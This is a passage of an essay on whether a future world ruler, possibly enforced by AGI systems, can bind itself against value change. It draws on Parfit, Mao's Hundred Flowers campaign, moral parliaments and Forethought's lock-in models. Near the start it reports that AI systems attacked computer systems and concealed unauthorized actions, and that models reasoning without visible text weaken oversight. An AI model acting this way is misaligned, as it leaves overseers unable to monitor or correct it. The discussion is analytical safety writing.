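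Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical training in good behaviour could still end up with different values because they had earlier been trained on documents about different specifications. Inspectors who checked only the last stage of an enforcer's training could therefore miss what the ruler had put into an earlier one.

Inspectors may also find it harder to notice when a system has gone wrong. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. His team at Anthropic studies models' internal workings, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems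 without writing out its reasoning. MacAskill's treaties depend on being able to read a system's goals from its weights, which nobody can yet do reliably.

These results come from companies that compete to release new models. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant institution would have an easier task, because it would need only systems of roughly human ability and could ban all others while it tested its own for as long as it liked. They regard their claims about storing an AGI's values and defending a dominant institution as solid, but are less certain that engineers can give an AGI the right goals and keep them from changing. Supporters and rivals can insist on an enforcer only before the ruler wins, when its builders would be working in a hurry. The builders would have plenty of time only after the victory, when nobody could force the ruler to let them finish.

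## Whether the binding survives a change in the ruler's values

Suppose the enforcer works and the ruler cannot break its promise. Decades later, the ruler's values have changed and it asks to be released. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a household version of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as only his "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

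Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably believe she is still bound. He compares her with someone who has promised never to give a friend cigarettes. The friend can't cancel that promise by begging, because addiction clouds his judgement, as the Sirens' song clouded Ulysses'. But most people believe that a person of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, Parfit thinks they should retreat. Under Spinoza's rule that ministers obey a king's standing laws over his latest command, the troops would attack.

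The husband is as sober as the general, so the wife can refuse him only if she thinks he is not the man she made the promise to. Parfit held that a person's survival consists in connections of memory, intention and character. When these have weakened enough, people may speak of a later self. The wife feels bound to the young man she married as she might to someone who had died and could no longer release her from the promise.

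### Drift, corruption and learning

The husband might have come to make his request in several ways. His values might have drifted during twenty years among other landowners, until he noticed that he no longer cared about the peasants, though he had heard no new argument. Or his values might have been corrupted, meaning that the reward for holding a belief led him to hold it. For example, he might have run up debts that the estates would pay off, and begun to find fault with socialism at about the time he needed the money.

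He might also have learned something. Perhaps peasants in a neighbouring province received land in the same way and lost it to moneylenders within two years, so he now wants to put his estates in a trust that nobody can sell. His younger self would probably have welcomed the news. Learning can also change the ideal itself. If he studied the best arguments on both sides and concluded that socialism was a mistake, his younger self might have called that corruption.

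The wife hears the same request in every case. If she always refuses, as she promised, the moneylenders may get the land. If she makes an exception for good reasons, a husband who needs money will also tell her about the moneylenders, and may sincerely believe he is asking because of them. A guard who cannot tell their motives apart has to treat both husbands alike, so stopping the corrupt one also means stopping the one who has learned something.

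A world ruler might want to repeal its law against closing newspapers because it no longer cares about the press, because it has a crime to hide, or because it has found that newspapers are printing instructions for making a plague.

### Tests for an honest change of mind

In a *Ulysses contract*, a person asks others to hold her to her present decision even if she later objects. Many legal systems let patients sign one that applies if they lose the capacity to make decisions, according to *Steering clear of Akrasia* (2023), a review of such contracts in clinical practice. To decide whether to ignore a patient's later objection, doctors then have to judge whether she has that capacity, which is easier than judging whether her values have changed for the worse.

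This test covers the smoker's craving and the Sirens, but it doesn't cover a ruler who repeals a press law after a calm discussion, because that ruler has full mental capacity by medical standards. Bhutan's parliament can remove a king for permanent mental disability, but not merely for becoming cynical.

In *Binding the Self*, Franklin-Hall (2023) proposes that a person may bind her later self only to the extent that her earlier decision better expresses the values she still holds than her later decision does. By this test, the husband in debt is bound if he still cares about the peasants, because the document expresses that concern better than his request does. The husband whose values drifted over twenty years is free, because he no longer holds the values behind the document. This is nearly the opposite of Parfit's result, in which the wife stays bound because her husband has lost his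 ideals.

Under Franklin-Hall's test, the binding would have authority over a ruler who is tempted but not over one whose values have changed completely. The public would probably need the most protection from the second kind of ruler. Somebody would also have to decide which values the ruler still holds, and the ruler will claim to know best.

The test suits choices that mainly affect the person who makes them. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) discusses one such case, whether carers should follow the former values of someone who holds them less firmly because of dementia. A ruler's choices mostly affect others. If the ruler promised the editors that it would leave their newspapers open, only the editors can release it from that promise. The ruler would still be bound if it stopped believing in a free press, just as a borrower still owes a debt he no longer cares about.

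The ruler could reply with Parfit's view that a promise may weaken as the promiser becomes less connected to the self that made it, and that a person may be unable to bind his later selves at all. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) uses this view against Parfit's own story, arguing that if the middle-aged husband is a new self, the estates are his inheritance, and the young man had no right to sign them away.

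A ruler can avoid some of this difficulty by making promises in the name of an office. A new finance minister must repay what the last one borrowed, whatever either believes, because the debt belongs to the state. Bhutan's present king likewise inherited a crown that already had limits. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, disputes the common assumption that a commitment is real only if it is self-imposed. If that is right, an heir's limits can be real commitments even though the heir did not choose them. But the heir's values may still change, and an obligation attached to the office won't stop an heir who no longer cares about it.

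Beck also noticed that the wife has lived through the same twenty years. If her husband has become a different person, she may have too, and the person she is now never promised anything. Judges, generals and voters change in the same way, often along with the ruler they are supposed to restrain.

### Guardians that stay the same

A digital guardian could keep its values fixed even as the ruler's change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how an institution run by AGI systems could prevent drift in its own values. The danger is again that learning may shift a system's goals, since its values may be tied to its habits of thought and rules of thumb, as human values seem to be.

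One method is to put important or unfamiliar decisions to a fresh copy of the stored original, telling it only what it needs to know. This is like letting the wife consult her husband at twenty-three whenever he wants, at forty-five, to revoke the document. For routine work, the institution can reset its systems often. Where a job requires long experience, systems that have learned less can supervise the experienced system and block anything catastrophic.

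Another method is a majority vote among copies with slightly different backgrounds. If each of eleven copies has an independent 10% chance of having drifted into a bad judgement, the chance that at least six have is about 0.03%. Voting doesn't help if some new experience affects every copy in the same way, since they will all make the same mistake.

Votes can also suppress learning, because they remove rare opinions and a new moral insight usually starts as one. If a sound but difficult argument has a 30% chance of persuading any one copy, a majority of eleven independent copies would accept it only about 8% of the time.

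The institution can also restrict what its systems encounter. If some argument repeatedly leads them to doubt the founding principles, the institution could build weak AI systems to recognise that argument and keep it away from the others. When a decision seems to require considering the argument, the institution could settle for a safe option, even if it isn't the best one.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman offer three signs that a system which has learned new things may have drifted:

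1. Its wishes plainly contradict the original's clearly stated values.
2. A less informed version, hearing a fair summary of what it now wants, is confident that it has broken a rule the less informed version never wanted broken.
3. Its conclusion depends on something that it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

Judging by these signs, one can mistake moral improvement for drift. Suppose a founder who owned slaves stored a copy of his mind with instructions to protect property forever, and a later version of him, after long reflection, freed the slaves. This would contradict his stated values, and the stored copy, given a fair summary, would be sure that the later version had broken a rule the copy never wanted broken. Abolition would therefore count as drift by the first two signs.

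The third sign does better, because a sound argument against slavery should persuade in any order, but a bribe or very effective propaganda might too. The founder's stored copy could hear the whole case against slavery instead of a summary, which would be fairer to the later version. But if the case persuaded the copy, the institution would face the same question about it, because it would no longer be an untouched original.

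The paper acknowledges that its methods can reduce every kind of change in values, including changes from reflection and from learning more about the world, which its authors hope many people would want. In an extreme version, the institution would forbid all reasoning that might plausibly shift its values, and philosophy would stop. Values that would not survive examination could then last because nobody examined them. An institution even more averse to change could also stop technological progress to avoid dilemmas its founders had not considered.

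More hopefully, the authors allow that institutions that pursue philosophy seriously might all end up behaving similarly, whatever values they began with. In that case, only an institution that refused to think about some questions could keep unusual values forever, and the authors hope that few would refuse.

A ruler might also apply such methods to its own mind. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. He describes a self-protecting preference, in which someone chooses to want to obey a favourite religious teacher and to keep wanting to. A ruler could similarly choose to want a free press and to keep wanting one. The edit would remove the temptation to close the newspapers, but it would also leave the ruler unable to change its mind about the plague instructions.

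### How a short hold on power becomes a long one

A ruler can build up lasting control gradually, through what Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity", by using ten secure years to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty. To illustrate MacAskill's argument, suppose that each period is twice as long as the last and that the leaders have an independent 95% chance of getting through each one. Their chance of ruling for ten periods, or 10,230 years, is about 60%. Their chance of ruling for twenty periods, or more than ten million years, is about 36%. They never need a plan that is more than 95% reliable. However, their chance of lasting forever stays above zero only if the risk in each period also shrinks quickly enough.

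Later periods may also take less effort to secure. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, people who wanted only to survive a few turbulent decades might need central enforcement of agreements and constant vetting of important AI systems. Once those were in place, making them far more durable might take little extra effort. MacAskill adds that the range of things locked in can also grow, since leaders might at first secure only their own positions and later make particular laws permanent. He thinks the point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

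An open constitution, one that protects criticism and lawful change, might become more durable by the same process. MacAskill suggests that America's founders may turn out to be an example. Their constitution has helped liberal values last for 250 years, and those values could last far longer if the United States won the race to superintelligence and AGI systems came to enforce institutions based on them. The same constitution also protected a terrible error, slavery, for decades. It provided a legal means of abolishing slavery, but abolition took a civil war as well as an amendment in 1865.

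How long an open constitution lasts depends on the chance of repeal each year. If that chance is h₁ in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on, the chance that the constitution is still in force after n years is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

which is close to e^−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) when the yearly chances are small. The constitution can last indefinitely only if the sum in the exponent stays finite.

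| Yearly chance of repeal | Still in force after 100 years | After 1,000 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, never falling | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 1%, halving each century | 37% | 13% | 13% |
| 0.1%, never falling | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 0.1%, halving each century | 90% | 82% | 82% |

If the yearly risk that the constitution fails halves each century, the yearly risks add up to 200 times the starting figure, and half of that total falls in the first hundred years. A safer start therefore helps more than faster improvement later. With a starting risk of 1% a year, the constitution's long-run chance of survival is 13%. Starting at 0.5% raises that chance to 37%. Starting at 1% but having the risk fall to a quarter of its previous level each century raises it only to about 26%.

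A ruler entrenching its own power can keep lowering the risk by jailing critics, censoring arguments and designing loyal successors. An open constitution can't use those methods because it has to let people argue for its repeal, so some risk may always remain. Even if that risk were only 0.01% a year, the constitution would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 100,000.

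The document could become more secure in other ways. Each repaired fault removes a reason to repeal all of it, and more people come to depend on it over time. An AGI enforcer could prevent unlawful repeal, but the risk of lawful repeal would remain.

A falling rate of repeal wouldn't prove that constitutions were getting stronger. Suppose a thousand countries each adopt a constitution, and half of the constitutions have a 1% chance of repeal each year while the other half have a 0.1% chance. After a century, about 183 of the weak ones and 452 of the strong ones remain. The average yearly risk among those in force has dropped from 0.55% to about 0.36%, although no constitution has become safer. A world ruler would have only one constitution, so even if it lasted a century, the ruler's subjects would be unsure whether it was strong or lucky.

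These figures also count every repeal as a failure, so they don't distinguish a coup from a ruler replacing a bad constitution with a better one after an honest debate. An 82% chance of survival is good news only if the constitution lets people correct its faults without repealing it.

### The dispute over secure power and character

The risk of repeal also depends on how power changes the person who holds it. In 2026 Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, debated this with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it. They imagined a person with an obedient superintelligent AI and absolute power over the world.

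Herd argued that secure power would improve most people. He thought most people wish others more good than harm, and that past rulers behaved badly largely because they were afraid, misinformed or short of resources. Many could expect torture or death if they lost power. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have nothing to fear, could get the truth by asking, and could make everybody rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd expected such a ruler to think more clearly and become kinder over decades or centuries. He put the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%, but stressed that he was very unsure.

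Herd defended concentrated power as less dangerous than giving many people AI systems able to invent new weapons. He did not say that having a single ruler was safe, and he would have preferred to slow AI development.

Herd's opponent, cousin_it, expected terrible outcomes. Leopold II treated Belgians well and the people of the Congo horribly during the same years, which cousin_it attributed to how much power Leopold had over each group. Herd answered that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with advanced machines would not need to take from anyone. But cousin_it thought people might fare worse under a ruler who didn't need them, since it could create new beings it liked better and discard the old ones.

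MacAskill is also pessimistic, for two reasons. People who seek supreme power are more likely than others to have the "dark tetrad" traits: sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Moral progress also often depends on people having to defend their views against opponents, which a dictator never has to do.

Herd thinks that a ruler that already holds secure power will probably not commit itself to a fixed path, because that would mean giving up freedom. If he is right, self-binding is less necessary, because a ruler is less likely to make a cruel creed permanent, but a ruler is also less likely to bind itself to keep the newspapers open. The fourth king of Bhutan, however, accepted limits on his power because he thought that people change.

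### What the psychological evidence supports

The largest study bearing on the dispute partly supports each side. Tyler Sabey and colleagues combined more than 400 studies of power, with nearly 270,000 participants. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) reports that people with power felt better, paid more attention to rewards and acted more freely. They were more likely to help others, but also to be aggressive and take risks. Sabey compares power to caffeine because it strengthens whatever would normally be there.

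On that account, Herd's conclusion holds for a ruler who starts out kind, and MacAskill's for one who starts out cruel. But power may not always bring out a person's settled character. Association for Psychological Science's *Being in Power Does Not Always Magnify Personality* describes an experiment in which people judged others from short descriptions. Those who felt powerful relied more on their usual ways of judging, unless a word game had just brought a different quality to mind, in which case they used that instead. People with less power hardly changed. This supports Herd's belief that circumstances shape behaviour, but it also suggests that whoever chooses what a ruler sees could have great influence.

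Studies of generosity are also inconclusive. Herd could cite *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025), a study of helpful acts that do nothing for the helper's own standing. But a broader analysis, *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), found no significant overall effect on helping. It combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people whom researchers had briefly made to feel powerful. The effect varied with how visible the helpful act was to others, and a world ruler could decide how much of its conduct anyone saw.

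The evidence on who gains power counts somewhat against MacAskill. *People with disagreeable personalities* (2020) reports two studies that measured how selfish, combative and manipulative people were before they started work, and how much power they held about fourteen years later. Disagreeable people held no more power than others. A smaller study of 181 fraternity and sorority members, *Evidence of Non-Corresponsive Causal Relationships Between Personality Traits and Social Power*, suggests that holding power may make people more assertive. But people usually need the approval of those around them to rise in an office or a student club. Someone who takes over the world with an army of machines needs much less approval, so selection for dark traits could be stronger in that case.

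Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe grew worse in office, while Jerry Rawlings of Ghana improved remarkably. *Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line* (Larcom, Sarr and Willems, 2016) explains both with a model in which past wrongdoing makes further repression more worthwhile, so a dictator can get stuck in repression he regrets. If he is stuck because his past crimes make him afraid of losing office, complete security might free him, as Herd would predict.

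In another model, however, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (*Political Life Cycles*) find that the longer a leader has held power, the less she spends on keeping her supporters loyal. She also provides fewer goods that benefit everyone, and favours private rewards. This happens in both democracies and autocracies. But the leader in this model still needs supporters, and a world ruler might not.

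None of the people studied in this research had unlimited and permanent power, and brief experiments are weak evidence about character over centuries. This research gives no good reason to accept Herd's 90%, but it also doesn't show that most people would become monsters.

Even a ruler disposed to improve could stop itself from improving. Herd's argument relies on long reflection, but the self-protective preferences MacAskill describes could lead a ruler to end reflection in an afternoon. Suppose that each year a ruler has a 2% chance of beginning the honest reflection Herd hopes for, and a 1% chance of editing its own mind to rule out reflection for good. The chance that reflection comes first is about two in three, however long the ruler lives. If something cut the yearly chance of such an edit to 0.1%, the chance that reflection comes first would rise to about 95%. A ruler unsure of its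 own wisdom would therefore have good reason to give up the power to edit its values, at least until it had thought for longer.

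## Disagreement and deliberation inside a single power

Thinking for longer will not help a ruler much if everyone around it agrees with it. Internal pluralism, or lasting disagreement inside the ruling power, could supply the missing objections. But plenty of autocrats have kept councils and printed readers' letters, so anyone judging a ruler's promise needs a way to tell real pluralism from an imitation. Three tests cover most of the difference:

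1. The ruler does not choose the dissenters.
2. The ruler cannot punish them for dissenting.
3. Their dissent can change what the ruler does.

Critics can correct a ruler's mistakes only if they are independent, safe from punishment, and able to make officials act. If the ruler appoints the newspaper editors, they will print only objections the ruler already tolerates. If the editors fear prison, they won't report a leaking dam. If no official has to act on their reports, the dam may still burst after everyone knows about the leak. The commanders in Chile's junta came close to meeting all three conditions, since each had his own force and could block a law, though the others did dismiss one of them.

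### The Hundred Flowers

In April 1956 Mao Zedong, who led China's Communist Party, announced a policy of letting a hundred flowers bloom in the arts and a hundred schools of thought contend in the sciences. Few people responded at first. The party had imprisoned dozens of intellectuals the year before, and nobody knew what they could safely say. Uprisings in Poland and Hungary later that year convinced Mao that communist officials were losing touch with the public. On 27 February 1957, in his speech *On the Correct Handling of Contradictions Among the People*, he encouraged people outside the party to criticise it. One of the campaign's slogans was a promise that nobody would be blamed for speaking.

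In May 1957, critics accepted Mao's invitation to speak out. Newspapers filled with complaints, and the authorities received millions of letters. Peasants wanted their land back, workers objected to unpaid overtime, and students at Peking University put up posters discussing multi-party elections. Most of the critics accepted socialism and wanted the party to run it better.

Mao learned a good deal from the criticism. In an article he circulated among party officials on 15 May, which appears in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, he wrote that most of the criticism was correct and that the party must accept it, even when it came from people he called Rightists. He also proposed to let the Rightists "run amuck for a time" so that the public would see them for what they were.

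On 8 June the party's main newspaper accused the critics of attacking the party. Eleven days later the party published a revised text of the February speech, which is the version reprinted in Mao's *Selected Works*. In it Mao lists six criteria for telling good speech from bad. He says the two most important are that speech should help socialism and that it should strengthen the leadership of the Communist Party. Mao added that people who disliked the criteria could still argue their case, but under his criteria any argument that someone else should lead counted as bad speech, whatever its merits.

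The Shanghai daily *Wen Hui Pao* was among the first targets. It had printed many of the attacks, and in June it apologised for having thought that the party wanted unqualified free speech. Mao called the apology inadequate in an editorial of 1 July, *Wen Hui Pao's Bourgeois Orientation Should Be Criticized* (1957). He also wrote that the promise not to blame the speaker did not cover Rightists who had acted on their words, though he saw no need to punish them by law for the time being.

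The party went on to label 550,000 people as Rightists by the official count, and one to two million by other estimates. Local officials had quotas to fill. Many of the victims went to labour camps. Lekner (2025) describes how classmates, teachers and finally the party-state turned on Xu Chengmiao, a journalism student in Shanghai, over a poem about flowers.

Mao had not picked the students and peasants who spoke up, so the campaign did fairly well on the choice of dissenters, but it did not protect them from punishment. The critics could persuade Mao that a complaint was justified, but they could not force him to act on it, let alone replace him.

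Some survivors believe that Mao set a trap from the start. He encouraged this belief, writing in the July editorial that the party's papers had deliberately left the attacks unanswered for a month so that the "poisonous weeds" would show above ground. Most historians now think that he was trying to look more in control than he had been, and that he had expected mild criticism from supporters and was alarmed by what he got. If they are right, critics have nearly as much to fear from a ruler who sincerely invites criticism as from one who is setting a trap. Even if Mao meant his invitation in February, it no longer protected critics by June, because their safety depended on his continuing to want them safe.

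The purge also taught people to keep bad news to themselves. In 1958 Mao began the Great Leap Forward, a rush into collective farming and industry. Local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, partly out of fear and partly because they were competing to please their superiors. Tens of millions of people starved. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him.

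### Consultation in one-party China

China's later leaders found ways of consulting the public that were safer for both sides. *Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren, 2017) explains how this can work without democracy. It defines deliberation as influencing people by giving reasons, without threats or payment. Democracy gives people powers, such as votes and rights. Deliberation and democracy usually go together, because people argue more freely when rights protect them. But a ruler can also listen to arguments, and even be persuaded by them, while still making every decision itself, which He and Warren call authoritarian deliberation.

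Some of the Chinese examples are impressive. In 2005, officials in the city of Wenling chose residents almost at random to discuss the local budget, and this was so popular that the city made it permanent. Haining, in Zhejiang province, set up a pool of a hundred jurors, forty of them ordinary citizens. A resident with a grievance can choose jurors from the pool, and the city must announce their votes on the spot. In Yanjin County, randomly selected citizens and elected representatives propose changes to the budget and decide on them by majority vote.

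The subjects have also become more serious. At a workshop in Beijing in 2005, Baogang He suggested that citizens' juries might deal with petitions against the government, and was told he was too idealistic. About ten years later, several local governments were using juries this way, and people at public forums were arguing about land seizures, demolitions and compensation. The number of official documents on public hearings rose from 193 in 2001 to 1,833 in 2010, then settled at around 1,500 a year. All this continued while Xi Jinping, who took over the party in 2012, tightened control over universities, dissidents and public debate.

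Wenling's budget forum draws names at random, so officials don't choose who speaks. The Haining juries and the Yanjin votes have some real influence. But the party decides which subjects people may discuss and where, and it keeps most forums local. People are fairly safe raising an approved subject at an approved meeting, but not calling for constitutional democracy. Villagers may win fair compensation for their land, but the forum gives them no way to remove the leaders whose policy took it.

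He and Warren think officials have practical reasons to consult. They need information that frightened subordinates will not give them, and a meeting they control is less dangerous than a protest. Consultation also lets them share the blame, since people who took part in a painful decision find it harder to complain about it afterwards. Sharing the blame works against error correction, because it makes it less clear who should answer for a mistake.

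Baogang He criticizes the practice but also argues, in *Deliberative Culture and Politics* (2014), that it may give a partly defensible account of how deliberation makes a government legitimate. Baogang He and Warren also describe how it could lead to democracy. People who are consulted come to expect it, and when discussion ends in open disagreement, officials sometimes hold a vote because they can no longer claim a consensus. But they know of no country that has become democratic this way, and they expect consultation to strengthen one-party rule in the short term. A ruler could therefore become harder to remove by hosting a lot of honest discussion and correcting thousands of local errors.

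### A parliament inside one mind

A ruler unwilling to share power might try to produce disagreement within its own reasoning. Philosophers have a model for this, designed for individuals who are unsure what is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes that a person imagine a "moral parliament" in which each moral theory she finds plausible has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide.

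In Newberry and Ord's example, a woman called Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a flat ban on pork. If she followed her favourite theory, she would order the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the clams, with a combined 50%. In the parliament, most delegates strongly oppose the pie, a few strongly oppose the clams, and nobody much minds the curry, so Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably agree on curry.

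If the option with the most votes always won, a party with 40% of the delegates would have little reason to bargain with a party that has 10%. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each question, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, so even a large party has reason to bargain for a small party's votes. In fact the option with the most votes wins, which avoids the risk of randomly choosing one that hardly anyone supports.

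Because the delegates are imaginary, Kira can stipulate that they never find out there is no lottery. A ruler who built a parliament of real AI delegates could not count on that. A party with 30% of the seats would expect to win about three lotteries in ten. If it lost ten in a row, which would happen by chance less than 3% of the time, it would begin to suspect that there was no lottery. Once the larger parties suspected it too, they would stop making concessions.

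The ruler also decides how many seats each theory gets. Suppose a ruler gives 60% credence to the view that it may close newspapers to keep order, and 40% to the view that it must never do so. The forty delegates for a free press might bargain for a rule that no newspaper closes without a public hearing. Then a newspaper exposes a scandal in the ruler's family. The ruler reconsiders and now gives only 5% credence to press freedom, so that view loses thirty-five of its delegates and the compromise disappears. A good argument may have changed the ruler's mind, but nobody else can check whether one did.

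By the tests for pluralism, then, the ruler chooses these dissenters and can expel them by changing its mind. The parliament still helps by stopping an honest ruler from acting on its favourite theory alone. Because a theory's seats depend on the ruler's credence in it, a fanatical theory also cannot take over just because it implies that everything is at stake. But a view gets no seats if the ruler gives it no credence. A founder who was certain that slavery was right would have no delegate for abolition, even though a ruler most needs other people to point out the errors it is certain about.

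The ruler could also steer the result through the order of business. Newberry and Ord show that their parliament can go round in circles. Suppose three theories have a third of the seats each, and rank three policies like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | A | B | C |
| Theory 2 | B | C | A |
| Theory 3 | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A ruler who wants C can put A against B first, so that A wins and then loses to C. By starting with a different pair, the ruler could get A or B instead. The problem goes away if the parliament considers all its decisions together, but Newberry and Ord concede that this would be too complex to give much practical guidance. They leave open when to call the parliament and when to repeal its decisions, and suggest that a full set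 of rules might be about as hard to find as an ideal form of government.

Freezing the seats would stop the ruler from expelling delegates but also stop the parliament from learning. Letting other people set the weights would work better, but the ruler would then be sharing power.

The forum post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* includes a variant in which the delegates are simulated versions of one person, each developed along a different path. They might disagree sharply, especially if some had spent decades among people the ruler had never met. But they all started as the same person, and whoever ran the simulation chose their paths.

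### How many people should share power

Real people differ from one another more than one person's possible selves do. *The value of moral diversity*, published by Forethought, estimates how many people should hold power if the only aim is a future close to the best possible. The estimate is between ten thousand and a million, provided that they differ from one another as much as two living people picked at random. It accounts for three benefits of diversity and one drawback.

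One benefit is the better chance of including someone devoted to the correct values, whom Forethought calls a bodhisattva, after the Buddhist figure who works for the good of all beings. If a proportion p of people are like this, the chance that a group of N includes at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Each extra powerholder is another chance to include a bodhisattva. In Forethought's model, most powerholders care mainly about a pleasant life in this galaxy and nearby ones, so distant galaxies are cheap. Bodhisattvas buy them, but so do rivals who want to use them for something incompatible. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal wealth, the bodhisattvas get B/(B + R) of the distant resources.

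The table assumes that each type makes up one in 10,000 people. The last column also assumes a one in 100,000 chance that any given powerholder is a destroyer, someone who would ruin everything for everyone.

| Powerholders | Chance of at least one bodhisattva | Bodhisattvas' expected share of distant resources | The same, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
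| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 0.002% |

Without destroyers, the expected share levels off at a half, because the two types are equally common. With them, it peaks at roughly 15,000 powerholders and then collapses. Destroyers are the only drawback of adding powerholders in Forethought's account. Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer, and on those figures it finds that adding people helps up to about 10,000. It still gives this drawback less weight than the benefits.

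The results depend heavily on guesses about the proportion of bodhisattvas, which Forethought puts between one person in four and one in a million. Ten powerholders would almost certainly include one at the high end of that range, while 10,000 would have only a 1% chance of including one at the low end.

Diversity also helps people provide what Forethought calls moral public goods, which everybody values a little. Suppose each powerholder cares a thousand times more about a private project than about a shared one, such as creating happy beings in distant galaxies. Nobody will contribute to the shared project alone. But if a thousand of them agree to contribute one unit each, each gives up one unit of the private project and gets a thousand units of the shared one, which is worth just as much to them. If more than a thousand agree, everyone gains. Forethought thinks the ratio could be as high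 as a million to one, in which case the benefit keeps growing until about a million people share power.

The remaining benefit, better reflection, bears most directly on error correction. Forethought expects that going from one ruler to between ten and a hundred would bring most of the gain from having equals who disagree. Adding more people, up to about 10,000, brings a different benefit, because one of them may hold a rare view containing an insight that the others would accept if somebody developed it properly. A single powerholder could get the same benefit by ordering AI systems to make the best case for every known set of values and to invent millions more. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do this.

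The model does not support letting a ruler keep its power and appoint a council of fifty. The model's powerholders own resources and can trade with each other, but if fifty advisers depend on the ruler, there is still only one powerholder. Such advisers are tempted to act as yes-men and may lack the means to develop their own ideas. The voting rule also matters. A lone bodhisattva among 10,000 equal owners can buy a galaxy, but in an assembly that decides everything by majority, she must persuade half the others.

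Forethought's warning that people who seize power together tend to be alike matters most for small groups. If a hundred conspirators came from ten circles of friends, and everyone in a circle thought alike, the chance that the group included a bodhisattva would be about 0.1%, the same as for ten strangers. Because Forethought's models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of person who tends to seize it, the author guesses that the best number of people to share power is higher than the models suggest.

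### The long reflection and its critics

Ord and MacAskill would give deliberation more time as well as more people. In Ord's scheme, humanity first reduces the risk of its own destruction to a very low level. It then enters the long reflection, working out what is worth doing before it does anything irreversible on a large scale, such as settling space. It sets about fulfilling its potential only after that. *Long reflection*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of effective altruism, cites proposals for how long this might take. Ord suggests centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill perhaps a million.

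A single power seems well placed to host a long period of reflection, because it could stop anyone from rushing ahead. The economist Robin Hanson finds that ability alarming. In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that ordinary choices by millions of people add up, within decades, to changes that nobody can practically reverse. Preventing irreversible change for centuries would therefore take a government strong enough to control many of those choices.

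A commenter in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that Hanson has different values, since he does not want to steer the future towards what people now care about. That may explain why he would not miss the benefits of a long reflection, but people with conventional values still have to worry about the government it would create. A more direct reply is that the ban on irreversible changes could cover only a few enormous steps, such as sending out ships to claim other galaxies, and leave people free to change their languages, religions and ways of life. If a single ruler already exists, the reflection would not have created it, and Hanson's objection would then be about what that ruler might forbid in the name of keeping options open, since it could easily call even a new political party an irreversible change.

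Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could eliminate the greatest risks before making any consequential decisions. Advocates can answer that the risks need only be small, but for a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, a reflection could run a risk of only about 0.1% per century. Keeping the risk that low might require permanent surveillance or a ban on whole fields of research, and a society that adopted either would already have settled some of the questions it meant to reflect on.

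Stocker also questions whether people could keep up the reflection for 10,000 years without harm to themselves, and whether moral philosophy can make progress away from real situations. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, adds that restricting physical progress could weaken people's reasoning and so hold back moral progress. For example, Americans and Europeans came to reject slavery partly through philosophy, but also by reading accounts by people who had been slaves and seeing economies that ran without slavery.

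In *The precipice*, Ord imagines most people carrying on with science, politics and their own lives, with many taking only a passing interest in the reflection. MacAskill would like to see many societies trying out different ways of living. Such arrangements meet much of Stocker's concern about real situations, but they make Hanson's concern harder to meet, because experiments in living change the people who take part. The ruler would also have to decide which experiments were too dangerous to allow.

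In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, proposed a much faster way to get the results. Under his proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, a superintelligent machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on the wishes that people largely share. Yudkowsky wanted it to consider all of humanity, not just its programmers. A ruler could commission this calculation instead of waiting ten thousand years for an answer.

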